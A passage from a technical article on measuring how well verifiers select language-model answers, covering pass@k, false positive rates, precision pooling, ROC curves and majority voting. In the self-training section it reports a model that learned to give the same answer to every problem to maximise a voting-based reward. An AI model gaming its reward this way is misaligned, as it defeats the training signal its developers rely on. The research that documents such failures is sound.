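| 10 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 22.0 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

With the same generator and verifier, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the gain but more than doubles the shortfall. On a hard question, correct answers are so rare that about two-thirds of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion.

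The table optimistically assumes that the verifier judges every sample independently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will probably accept it again, so a verifier that accepted the trap answer on a hard question would keep accepting it. The same paper proves that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most the average false positive rate times the number of samples. For a verifier that accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, that is at most one percentage point over ten samples. At a thousand samples the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

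*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also found that pass@k kept rising with more samples while selection accuracy levelled off. When the correct answer appeared only a few times among the samples, the verifier often ranked a wrong solution first. Training a verifier on similar problems and using a stronger generator helped most reliably, but neither closed the gap consistently.

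Pass@k is still the right measure for one purpose, because it is the exact upper limit on accuracy for any rule that selects from a given set of samples. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) checks this directly, using 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. Selecting with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, which matches pass@32. Flipping 10% of that verifier's verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%.

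Some tasks come with a checker good enough to bring accuracy close to the pass@k ceiling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. But *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most tasks have no such checker, so pass@k describes what a model could do with a verifier it won't have. That is a good reason not to treat pass@k as a forecast of accuracy in use. The ceiling is still useful to know, because if pass@k is 60%, improving the verifier alone cannot raise accuracy to 70%.

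Sampling temperature can also distort a comparison. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied answers help only when there are many tries. If an experimenter reports each score at its own best temperature, the two scores come from different samples, so the difference between them can't be split into a gain and a shortfall.

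### Guessing at large k

A generator that guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time. With ten guesses per question, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.4%. If the verifier also picks at random, selection accuracy stays at 25% and the shortfall is 69.4 points. That shortfall comes from repeated guessing, not from hidden ability that a better verifier could uncover. A good verifier could still raise the score, but only by working out the answers itself.

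Questions with numerical answers have the same problem if the range of plausible answers is small. In an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on a set of probability problems. Its pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 samples per problem. But the test set contained only 30 different answers, and random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 tries about 97% of the time.

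Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text some probability will solve every problem given enough samples. In their results, Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000, which is hard to read as mathematical ability. No Pythia model solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 tries. They suggest that Pythia saw too little code in training. Another likely reason is that a model can produce a correct number by chance much more easily than a working program.

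Some rare successes come from sound reasoning rather than guessing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one correct answer rested on sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found that over 90% followed valid steps. In the geometry experiments, by contrast, only a small fraction of the correct answers checked in a blinded audit had defensible reasoning behind them. The share of pass@k that comes from luck therefore seems to vary a lot between tests, and finding it requires reading the solutions.

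Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recommend keeping k between 2 and 32 so that the score reflects reasoning more than repeated guessing. This range suits problems with many possible answers, but ten samples are already too many for four-option questions.

### Counting only reliable successes

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right at least a fraction τ of the time. If pᵢ is the success rate on question i and there are Q questions,

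G(τ) = (number of questions with pᵢ ≥ τ) / Q

A low τ counts every question that the model sometimes gets right, and a high τ counts only those it gets right reliably.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. As τ increases, 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ grows at a rate of k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For one question with success rate p, adding up that growth from 0 to p gives

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

Each question therefore contributes at every threshold up to its own success rate, which are exactly the thresholds at which it counts towards G(τ). Averaging over all the questions gives

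pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ add up to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution. When k is 1, every threshold has equal weight, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ. When k is 10, thresholds below 0.1 have 65% of the weight. When k is 100, thresholds below 0.05 have more than 99% of it, so pass@k measures almost only whether the model ever gets a question right.

In the invented test, Cover@τ is 100% for thresholds up to 0.05, then 80% up to 0.40, 50% up to 0.90, and zero above that. For k = 10, the weights on the three ranges with nonzero coverage are 40.1%, 59.3% and 0.6%. The weighted average is 40.1 + 47.4 + 0.3 = 87.8%, the same pass@10 as before.

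Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always gets half the questions right and never the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%, so a perfect verifier choosing among ten samples would add almost 50 points to A's score and nothing to B's. At a threshold of 0.8, however, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Without a verifier, a user might well prefer B, at least if they could tell which half of the questions it gets right.

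Cover@τ reduces the effect of guessing only if the threshold τ is above the chance rate. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, so its Cover@0.2 is 100%. Cover@τ also scores only final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from bad reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer.

### When training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k

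Reinforcement learning on automatically graded answers usually raises pass@1. Yue and colleagues compared models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after such training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

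Song and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their self-training models. With each round of training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so trained themselves towards common wrong ones.

Zhou (2026) calls this effect pass@k inversion in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with GRPO, a standard algorithm, and measured the whole pass@k curve.

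| Samples per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, pass@k (%) | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After training, pass@k (%) | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, eight in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same mark, so the group provides no direct signal. Meanwhile, training on other questions makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct answer may disappear before GRPO can reinforce it.

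Zhou's overall drop at 256 samples is only 0.8 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. He also reports a 39-point drop on questions that the original model solved only rarely. That figure is harder to trust because he counts an average of 654 such questions lost to training but only 201 lost questions of all kinds, so the two counts can't describe the same set of questions. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose slightly. Yue and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that inversion happens because they cover a broader range of models and tasks.

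Dragoi and colleagues doubt that inversion means a loss of ability, since the original model's lead at large k may come from more varied guesses. On problems that differed from those in training, the original model answered only 1.1% of questions correctly in at least 80% of its attempts. After GRPO, that share was 12.0%. But Yue and colleagues also found inversion in programming, where a model can hardly pass every test by luck, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

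Inversion is also avoidable. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on questions it rarely solved, which raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models that received help from a teacher on problems near or beyond their limits. An experimenter who draws no more than 32 samples might never see the inversion, since ordinary GRPO raised pass@32 on every test that Le and colleagues tried.

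Training changes the gaps even where pass@k hardly changes. Suppose a verifier choosing from 256 samples picks a correct answer on 45% of Zhou's questions, both before and after training. The verification gain falls from 34.8 points to 19.9, because a single sample is now more likely to be correct, while the selection shortfall falls only from 24.1 to 23.3. If the model judges supplied answers as well as it did before, its two-test difference also falls by 14.9 points. A researcher who tracked only the gain or the two-test difference might conclude that checking had become less reliable, when the model had become better at answering. The gain that Song and colleagues measured shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds of self-training, perhaps partly for the same reason.

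## Scoring the verifier: recall, false positives and precision

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. If the generator can keep sampling, rejecting a correct answer usually only delays the search, since another correct one may turn up later, but accepting an incorrect answer can end the search with the wrong result. The share of pass@k a verifier recovers depends on how often it makes each mistake and how common correct answers are among the samples.

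### Five scores from one table

Suppose the generator answers every question in the invented test ten times, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. (The earlier example of a verifier choosing from up to 1,000 samples assumed that it accepted only 10% of incorrect answers.) On average, the 1,000 verdicts divide like this:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | All answers |
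|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 522 | 126 | 648 |
| Rejected | 58 | 294 | 352 |
| All | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

Researchers calculate several scores from such a table.

| Score | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | (522 + 294) / 1,000 = 81.6% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct answers that the verifier accepts | 522 / 580 = 90% |
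| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts | 126 / 420 = 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of incorrect answers that the verifier rejects | (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | 522 / 648 = 80.6% |

Some papers report the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR, or the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR.

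A verifier's accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct. On the hard questions alone, where 95% of answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is useless but still 95% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

### How much filtering helps

Take a single question that the generator answers correctly with probability p. Out of all its answers, a share p·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·FPR is incorrect and accepted. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

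precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If the generator keeps answering until the verifier accepts something, this is the probability that the final answer is correct. Subtracting p gives the verification gain, which simplifies to

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Unless p is 0 or 1, every part of this expression is positive except possibly TPR − FPR. Filtering therefore helps exactly when the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones. If the two rates are equal, the verifier discards answers at random and accuracy doesn't change. If TPR is lower than FPR, filtering reduces accuracy. The gain formula is the earlier covariance formula, rewritten in terms of the two rates.

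Here is what the verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 adds at different levels of generator accuracy:

| Generator's accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| 40 | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| 90 | 96.4 | 6.4 |

The gain varies by a factor of four even though the verifier stays the same. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. As in Weaver, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 here. At 20% accuracy, odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. At 90%, odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, but accuracy had little room to improve. The gain peaks at 26.8 points when the generator is right about 37% of the time, so the same verifier can look good or bad depending on the generator and the test.

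Only the ratio of the two rates affects precision, so a much stricter verifier can be just as useful. Suppose it accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. With unlimited samples, it reaches the same final accuracy as the more lenient verifier, even though its accuracy on the invented test is 55.2%, below the 58% for accepting everything. On a hard question, it accepts about one sample in nine, compared with one in three for the lenient verifier. With only ten samples per question, and a random pick whenever it rejects them all, its final accuracy is about two points lower.

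Recall matters much more when there is only one sample, because no other sample can replace a correct one that the verifier rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, another set of real software bugs. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt. When a language model had to approve each fix first, the rate fell to 25.1% because the model rejected some fixes that worked. It must have accepted about 77% of the working fixes (25.1/32.5).

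### Averaging over questions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as generators and verifiers on nine benchmarks. They also found accuracy to be a poor guide, because a more accurate verifier did not necessarily improve the final answers more. They instead proposed verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Precision is the accuracy that a system approaches if it keeps resampling until the verifier accepts an answer.

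That is true for one question at a time. In their appendix, however, Lu and colleagues calculate precision by putting the generator's accuracy, the TPR and the FPR for a whole dataset into the formula. This pools all the accepted answers in a dataset, and they then average the results over datasets. Pooling gives more weight to questions on which the verifier accepts more answers, as it does in the invented test:

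| Group | Precision (%) | Share of questions (%) | Share of accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.4 | 50 | 64.8 |
| Medium | 66.7 | 30 | 25.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 20 | 10.2 |

Precision is 80.6% when weighted by accepted answers, as in the two-by-two table, and 70.9% when weighted by questions. A user who asks each question once and gets one final answer will see 70.9%, so the verification gain is 12.9 points, rather than the 22.6 points implied by 80.6%.

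The difference between the two averages has a simple form. If s is the share of answers that the verifier accepts on a question, then

pooled precision = average precision + covariance of s and precision / average s

Pooling overstates the result when the verifier accepts more answers on the questions where its acceptances are more reliable. This always happens if recall and the false positive rate are each constant across questions, recall is higher than the false positive rate, and the questions differ in difficulty. With a real verifier the bias could go the other way, for example if it readily accepts a popular wrong answer to a hard question.

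Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, by resampling. They paired each of 12 smaller models with every model in the group, including itself, and let the generator try up to ten times, keeping the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, and more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models. But the correlation would be just as high if every verifier gain were doubled, so the check gives little evidence of how many points a verifier will add. The pooled version is more practical because it needs only one answer per question, while estimating precision on each question takes many.

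In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, calculated the share of accepted answers that were correct, and averaged that share over questions. This way of averaging matches the resampling limit. If the verifier rejected all 64 answers, they used the accuracy without filtering.

Pooling can also distort predictions of how much a better verifier would help. In one experiment in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, each verdict came from one of eight language models picked at random, and a majority of verdicts decided whether to accept an answer. On GPQA science questions with 64 answers each, using nine verdicts instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. The forecast based on pooled rates was 10.0 points, while a forecast that kept each question's difficulty together with the verifiers' performance on that question was 4.6.

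### Choosing the candidates

Zhou and colleagues measured recall and the true negative rate on eight of the 64 answers to each question, choosing four correct and four incorrect where possible. This balance provides enough answers of each kind to estimate both rates. It would still be hard to achieve on the hard questions in the invented test, because 64 samples would contain an average of only 3.2 correct answers, and more than half of those questions would have fewer than four.

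Precision on a balanced set is TPR/(TPR + FPR), which doesn't include the generator's accuracy. For our verifier it is 75%, which is far too high for the hard questions, where only 13.6% of accepted answers are correct, and too low for the easy ones. To predict final accuracy, an experimenter has to combine the measured TPR and FPR with the generator's actual accuracy on each question.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of correct answers to a single question, but they can when averaged over a test. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers to easy questions, 80% to medium ones and 50% to hard ones. If answers are kept in their natural proportions, easy questions supply 450 of every 580 correct answers, and recall over all answers is 91.1%. If each question supplies the same number of correct answers, recall is 81.5%.

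Recall seems to vary with problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, while their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. Verifiers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the candidate. This method fails when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer contained this kind of mistake.

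The choice of incorrect answers used to test a verifier can matter even more than their proportion. Suppose that on the hard questions in the invented test, 5% of samples are correct, 60% are trap answers and 35% are other wrong answers. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 80% of the trap answers and 10% of the other wrong ones. Testing it with only non-trap wrong answers would give an FPR of 10% and a predicted precision of 32.1% on hard questions. In use, the FPR on those questions is 54.2% and the precision is 8.0%. The safest source of wrong answers is the generator whose answers the verifier will check, particularly since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' mistakes were harder to detect.

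### The ceiling from false positives

Unlimited sampling makes up for correct answers that the verifier rejects, but not for incorrect answers that it accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined this problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with tests. It used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+, which covers the same tasks, as ground truth.

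One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted the numbers to integers, which is wrong for a number like 2.5. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the extended ones.

If a model keeps writing programs until one passes the original tests, its accuracy approaches its precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. Precision was lower for weaker models, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the best models, even with unlimited attempts. These models are now old, but resampling still can't make a weak model match a strong one whose pass@1 is higher than the weak model's precision. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

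Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, or 1 − precision. In the two-by-two table, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that pass. These measures can move in opposite directions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* presents its analysis as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but it measures the table's FPR, which rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

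Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong ones pass. If every correct program passes, 11.9% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is much more likely to pass.

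Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are best if a wrong program does more harm than no program. They gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted points for an incorrect one that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. There is a best number, even though the tests are equally unreliable on every attempt, because the easy tasks mostly pass on the first attempt or two. Later attempts go disproportionately to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

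Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows how fast this happens. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. From these numbers we can calculate the chance that a program is correct if it is the first to pass:

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Chance that it is correct (%) |
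|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 38.1 |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when a program that passes the verifier has more than a 50% chance of being correct, so the model should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the chance must be above 66.7%, and the model should try only once. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the chance must be above 90.9%, and the model shouldn't try at all.

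In experiments with real programs, the best number of attempts at a cost ratio of 4 was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. Across all the experiments it was often below ten, though it was much higher for some models at low cost ratios. These limits come from the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, further attempts eventually stop raising expected accuracy but can't lower it.

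Adding judges to reduce false positives raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio of TPR to FPR. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised recall from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and final accuracy hardly changed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* traces this to shared mistakes, since a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges and so passed a majority vote. Disagreement among the judges was more useful on GPQA, where the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than a single verdict did.

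### Moving the threshold

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and the user sets the threshold for accepting it. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the FPR. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, counting ties as half.

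In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that for a given question, this curve and the generator's accuracy p determine final accuracy. The proof covers best-of-n selection and rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps answering until an answer's score reaches the threshold. For rejection sampling, final accuracy equals the precision at that threshold, and the average number of samples is 1/(p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

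As the threshold rises, recall and the FPR usually both approach zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at its starting point. If T′(0) is that slope, accuracy with unlimited sampling approaches

p·T′(0) / (p·T′(0) + 1 − p)

Best-of-n selection has the same limit, which is 100% if some threshold accepts a few correct answers and no incorrect ones. The highest-scoring answers therefore determine the limit, although they may be only a small share of all answers.

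For example, the generator gets a medium question from the invented test right 40% of the time. Verifier A only accepts or rejects, with our usual recall of 0.9 and false positive rate of 0.3. Verifier B accepts the same answers, but also gives a top mark to 30% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.80 for A and 0.84 for B. With two samples, picking the higher-scoring one raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1), where p is the generator's accuracy. The gain is 14.4 points with A and 16.3 with B. With many samples, accuracy levels off at 66.7% with A and 95.2% with B.

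Over the whole hypothetical test, accepting only answers that get B's top mark would eventually give 90.6% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for A. This would be slow, because a hard question would need about 41 samples on average. Comparing the two verifiers on only two samples per question would give little reason to expect such a difference.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Results from a small number of samples can be consistent with accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100% with more samples. Even if the curve is concave, meaning that each loosening of the threshold adds less recall for the same increase in the FPR, results from few samples usually don't show whether a verifier has stopped helping or will eventually be perfect. On GSM8K, they used two Qwen3 models, one eight times the size of the other, to check a small model's answers. Both verifiers gave the same accuracy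 with few samples but different accuracy with more.

They also proved that when the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n selection for the same average number of samples per question. In their experiments, this advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. The comparison sets no limit on how long rejection sampling can run, and a strict threshold can make some searches very long.

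Pooling answers to different problems can also inflate the area under a ROC curve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports an area of 0.79 for a verifier of software fixes when fixes for different bugs were pooled, but 0.75 when fixes were compared only with others for the same bug. The verifier tended to give higher scores to fixes for easier bugs, which raises the pooled area but doesn't help in choosing between fixes for the same bug.

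A fixed threshold can also make comparisons between generators misleading. With one, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had generally scored the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong.

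### When correct answers are rare

Open research problems reverse the usual priorities. A system may produce hundreds of attempted proofs, only a few of them valid, and a human expert has to read every proof the verifier accepts. Rejecting a valid proof could lose a discovery that can't be quickly replaced. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a verifier by the share of invalid proofs it rejects, subject to a limit on the share of valid proofs it rejects.

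They measure the experts' workload as the number of accepted proofs per valid one:

proofs to review = 1 + (1 − p)·FPR / (p·TPR)

The average number of accepted proofs that experts must read to find a valid one is 1/precision. When p, the share of proofs that are valid, is small, even a modest false positive rate creates a lot of work. If 1% of proofs are valid and a verifier accepts 95% of those and 30% of the rest, experts must read about 32 accepted proofs for each valid one.

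Nie and colleagues propose OSVerify, a method that splits proof checking into two jobs. One prompt is used to find possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller pieces of it. Another is used to judge whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They argue that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one, which is a kind of generation-verification gap within verification. On a set of research-level proofs, the area under the curve was 0.68 when a model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific errors.

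The table below compares the methods on the competition-level benchmark Putnam100, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, when the verifier can reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The last column assumes that 1% of proofs are valid and that the verifier rejects exactly 5% of those.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Proofs to review per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0 | 100 |
| Voting among repeated verdicts | 38.4 | 65 |
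| OSVerify | 70.4 | 32 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6 | 12 |

Nie and colleagues set a limit of 5% on the share of valid proofs a verifier could reject. A single verdict exceeded that limit and had no threshold to adjust, so it did no better than having no verifier. Voting produces a score, the share of verdicts that reject the proof, so a user can require near-unanimity before discarding a proof. The limit was applied to the test proofs, so a threshold fixed in advance might reject more valid proofs on new problems.

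*When to Trust the Cheap Check* studies systems that combine a fast, unreliable check with a slow, trustworthy one, such as review by a human expert. It shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on the fast check's score. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the slow check. For example, suppose wrongly accepting an answer carries a penalty of 10, wrongly rejecting one carries a penalty of 5, and using the slow check, which is always right, carries a penalty of 1. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected penalty is 10(1 − q) for accepting it and 5q for rejecting it. Both are higher than the slow check's penalty when q is between 0.2 and 0.9.

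This only works if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. To save any work, the scores must also be sharp, meaning mostly close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every answer in the invented test a score of 0.58 would be calibrated over the test as a whole, but it would send every answer to the slow check.

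## Majority voting and equal computation as baselines

On the invented test, the verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones reached 70.9%, which is 12.9 points higher than a single answer. Majority voting with enough samples reaches 80% on the same test, 9.1 points higher than the verifier.

### How voting works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed voting as a replacement for taking a model's single most likely answer, and called it self-consistency. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples so that it reasons step by step. The model then writes many different solutions, and software extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and there are m samples, the winner is the answer a with the highest count

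votes(a) = 1(a₁ = a) + … + 1(a_m = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. The reasoning that led to each answer plays no part in the count.

With 40 samples per question, voting raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting helps because a problem often has several valid routes to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The medium questions in the invented test follow this pattern, so the right answer nearly always wins a large vote even though only 40% of the samples give it.

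In the table below, voting and the verifier use the same number of samples. The table assumes that the trap is the only wrong answer that repeats, and that software breaks ties at random. In the last column, software picks at random among the accepted answers, as before.

| Samples per question | Voting (%) | Verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
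| 5 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 70.9 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 70.9 |

A second sample doesn't improve majority voting, because two answers either agree or tie. With five or more samples, voting is ahead. Its accuracy levels off at 80% because it gets all the easy and medium questions right and all the hard ones wrong.

### When more votes make the answer worse

On a hard question where a single sample is right 5% of the time, a vote among ten is right only about 0.4% of the time, because a common wrong answer nearly always wins. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) state in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that with enough samples, the most likely answer always wins the vote, so voting succeeds only if that answer is correct. For one claim in a fact-checking test, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost never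 be right.

Accuracy on a test that mixes both kinds of question can therefore rise with more votes and then fall. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Accuracy is 67.0% with one sample, 70.4% with three, 71.1% with five and 70.9% with seven, and then falls towards 60%. The first few votes mostly fix occasional errors on the questions the model usually gets right. After that, few of these errors remain, while accuracy on the other questions keeps falling.

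For tests like this one, where voting helps at first, the paper derives the best number of samples:

K* = 2 · log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

Here α is the share of questions on which the model is usually right, p₁ is its success rate on those, and p₂ is its success rate on the others. For the example, the formula gives 5.2, which rounds to five. On the fact-checking test, GPT-3.5's accuracy did rise and then fall as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. Accuracy on the invented test as a whole shows no such fall, because the model is expected to get only one of the hard questions right to begin with, so more votes can't lower its score much.

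### Whether voting is itself a verifier

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as any function that picks one answer from several samples. It defines the generation-verification gap as the verification gain, and counts voting's advantage over a single answer as such a gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes voting as "a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution". By this convention, voting alone gives the invented test a gap of 22 points, without a model judging any answers.

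The convention suits Shafayat and colleagues' goal of training a model on mathematics problems without reference answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for each one that agreed with the majority. This can work as long as voting has a positive gain, even if nothing checks the answers. On two of three training sets, the results came close to those of training with reference answers.

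On the third and hardest set, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which made the votes unanimous and the reward as high as possible. Voting measures only agreement, so it couldn't detect the failure. Training stayed stable when Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers once, from the original model, and used those answers throughout.

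Researchers who use voting as the baseline assume that verification should draw on something other than how often an answer occurs. The case for this is clearest with a verifier that ignores the solution it is given, solves the question again and accepts if the two answers match. If the verifier is the same model as the generator and does this many times for each candidate, the candidate with the highest acceptance rate will have the most common answer. On the invented test, this verifier would gain 22 points over pass@1 and nothing over voting. Zhou and colleagues found that real verifiers often do something similar. A prompted verifier may even do worse than voting. In the Weaver experiments, self-verification averaged 66.9% and voting 72.2%.

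A verifier that loses to voting can still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The verifier in the table is three times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one on every question. It gets about 2.7 of the 20 hard questions right, while voting gets none. It loses overall because picking one accepted answer at random ignores the agreement among correct answers.

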